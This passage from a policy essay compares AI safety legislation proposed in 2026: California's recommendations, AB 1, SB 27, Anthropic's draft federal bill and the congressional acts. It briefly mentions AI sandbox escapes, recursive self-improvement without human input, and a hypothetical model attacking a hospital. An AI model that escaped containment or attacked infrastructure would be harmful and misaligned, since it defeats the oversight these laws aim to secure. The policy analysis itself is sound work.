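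A much wider definition could produce more reports than officials can read. Arnold and Llerena would therefore have companies report most incidents periodically, in a form that could combine several cases and leave out names. Only the most severe incidents would need an immediate response. They also warn against tying reports to risk assessments without setting a minimum standard for those assessments, because a company could then avoid finding bad news by testing less.

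They favor giving an agency limited power to refine the list of reportable events. That makes sense because reports are meant to tell the government something it doesn't know. A sandbox escape was news in July 2026, but if escapes become common, officials may learn more from a monthly count, with detailed reports reserved for new kinds of events. An agency could make such changes by adjusting its forms, whereas a legislature would need to amend the law each time.

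### California's November recommendations

In September Newsom signed an executive order telling state agencies to plan for stricter AI rules. The order revived the "kill switch" from the bill he had vetoed two years earlier (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). In response, the Government Operations Agency wrote *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* after consulting four outside experts and the state's emergency services office.

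The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), published on November 18, sets out the main recommendations:

- The state should set baseline safety standards for all AI companies.
- Companies should undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment.
- They should report more kinds of incidents and have verified plans for containing and shutting down their models.
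- The state should be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.
- It should also be able to cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement.

The second and third recommendations address the gap that the Hugging Face attack exposed, because they would apply before release and cover more incidents. The first departs from SB 53's approach by setting a standard for all companies. That standard would not depend on a compute threshold, so an efficient training method could not take a model outside it. But it would also remove some of the protection for small firms, and the effect on them would depend on how light the baseline was.

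The cap on recursive self-improvement needs a careful definition. The governor's office describes recursive self-improvement as a model designing its own successor "without human input". If the rule used that wording literally, a company could avoid it by having an engineer approve each step, even if AI did almost all the work. A rule based on how much research AI does would be harder to avoid, but compliance would be harder to measure.

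Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on the recommendations after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Legislators introduced two major bills on December 7, before the first yearly recommendations under SB 53 were due.

AB 1, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would rewrite SB 53. Mowshowitz (2026) summarizes it in *RTFB* as the existing law with stronger enforcement, evaluators working inside the companies and a threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The bill would also treat recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk and create an emergency shutdown procedure. Mowshowitz supports it, provided some technical problems are fixed.

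SB 27, by Senator Josh Becker, would regulate the speed of development. It would cover developers that had spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research in the past year and had trained at least one model with more than 10^25 FLOP. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, describe two rules that would begin on April 1, 2027:

1. A developer could devote no more than a set share of its computing power to frontier research, including training, experiments and AI agents that do research.
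2. For a set period after the last change to a model's weights, the developer could not use the model to automate frontier research. It could still train and test the model, sell access to it or use it for safety and security.

The second rule gives companies a reason to finish a model before using it. If the delay is 90 days, a model finished on March 1 could assist with research from May 30. Retraining it on May 1 to fix a flaw would restart the delay and move that date to July 30. A company might postpone a safety fix to avoid this, so regulators may need an exception for small corrections.

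Neither rule requires anyone to decide whether a model has reached a particular stage. Officials would need to verify how a company uses its computers and when it last changed a model, which is difficult but more concrete than judging whether a model could replace a research team. According to Mowshowitz, the bill could also lead to speed limits or absolute limits on capability, which the government would adjust over time. Those limits would bring back all the difficulties of measurement.

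Lifland and colleagues are enthusiastic about SB 27, but they advised one of its sponsors and so are not neutral. Mowshowitz reports that an OpenAI employee who writes as Roon supports parts of the bill but worries about limiting the share of compute. The April starting date is another obstacle, because the legislature could meet it only by passing the bill as an urgency measure, which needs two-thirds of both houses.

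### Anthropic's bill and the proposals in Congress

In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. The bill also uses the lower compute threshold and would classify models above 10^25 FLOP as frontier systems, as the company has recommended since June. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised President Trump on AI, objected that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

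A rough calculation shows why the concern is reasonable. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent. Training with 10^25 FLOP would then take about 6.9 million chip-hours and cost about $14 million, compared with about $140 million for 10^26 FLOP. Many startups can raise $14 million, and the price will fall as chips improve. But adding a test of revenue or research spending would address this better than keeping the higher threshold, which would also exempt efficient models from the largest companies.

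Safety advocates criticized the same draft as too weak. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, considers it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bipartisan proposal, and argues that the draft could make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. A low threshold can bring more companies under a law without making the law strict.

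Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft did not contain everything the company wanted. He wrote that some of the company's ideas about pacing were so new that it was still working out whether they could become legislation (statement reproduced in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz, 2026). *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company agreed to revise the bill.

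By December 4, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

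The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, is the one proposal that would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. It would also put government evaluators inside AI companies, which would help officials check whether companies were obeying such a limit. However, most of its measures would start only after 18 months. At the latest rate, METR's time horizon would grow about 32-fold in that time.

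No single measure captures every kind of progress, so an agency that enforced a limit on the speed of AI progress would need the power to change both the limit and the measure. Congress would then be giving officials great influence over a large industry with little guidance on how to use it.

### Certainty or flexibility?

The argument for a fixed compute threshold is that everyone can apply it. Developers can estimate compute before training and auditors can verify it, so covered companies can prepare the necessary staff and documents, and small companies far below the threshold can ignore the law.

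A flexible test of a model's abilities can cover an efficient model that a compute threshold would miss, or one built with a method that nobody expected. But the developer may not know until after training whether the law applies. Such tests also leave so much to judgment that two officials could reasonably reach different decisions about the same model, and a company could contest either decision.

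The choice of a second test matters almost as much as the compute threshold. Three invented developers show the difference.

| Developer | Largest model | Revenue | Research spending | SB 53's heavier duties | EU presumption | SB 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient leader | 6 × 10^25 FLOP | $10 billion | $5 billion | No | Yes | Yes |
| Well-funded newcomer | 2 × 10^26 FLOP | None | $2 billion | No | Yes | Yes |
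| Startup | 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP | $20 million | $60 million | No | Yes, but can object | No |

SB 53's heavier duties would miss all three developers, because each of the first two falls below one of its thresholds. The EU's rules would cover all three at first and rely on the Commission to release the startup if it posed no systemic risk. SB 27's combination of thresholds separates the startup from the other two without any judgment about ability, mainly because it counts research spending instead of sales. Companies might try to avoid it by moving research to affiliates, but hiding a billion dollars of spending would be harder than training below a compute threshold.

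A low fixed threshold works well for a light duty, such as a yearly report to the state, but it is less suited to an emergency shutdown. If officials could shut down any model above 10^25 FLOP and none below it, they could shut down a harmless model but might be unable to stop a smaller one that was attacking a hospital. Officials should instead need evidence about the model's behavior, and the company should have a quick way to challenge their decision.

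The European approach combines some of the advantages of both. Developers must notify the Commission when their models cross a numerical threshold, and officials can correct misclassifications in either direction. But no developer below the threshold can be completely sure that the law won't apply to it. The risk is slight for most small companies, because the Commission has to give reasons based on listed criteria and would have little reason to act on a startup with modest models.

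Letting an agency change the threshold would help California, but the Commerce Department's unfinished rule shows that an agency may not use such a power in time. An agency could also raise the threshold under pressure from industry, just as companies have loosened their own policies. A legislature could reduce both risks by writing a default change into the law, such as cutting the threshold to a third of its previous level each year unless the agency publishes reasons for a different figure. Starting from 10^25 FLOP, the threshold would fall to about 1.1 × 10^24 after two years. At the chip prices assumed above, that much computing costs about $1.5 million, so the law would also need to exempt firms below a set level of research spending to avoid covering thousands of small ones.
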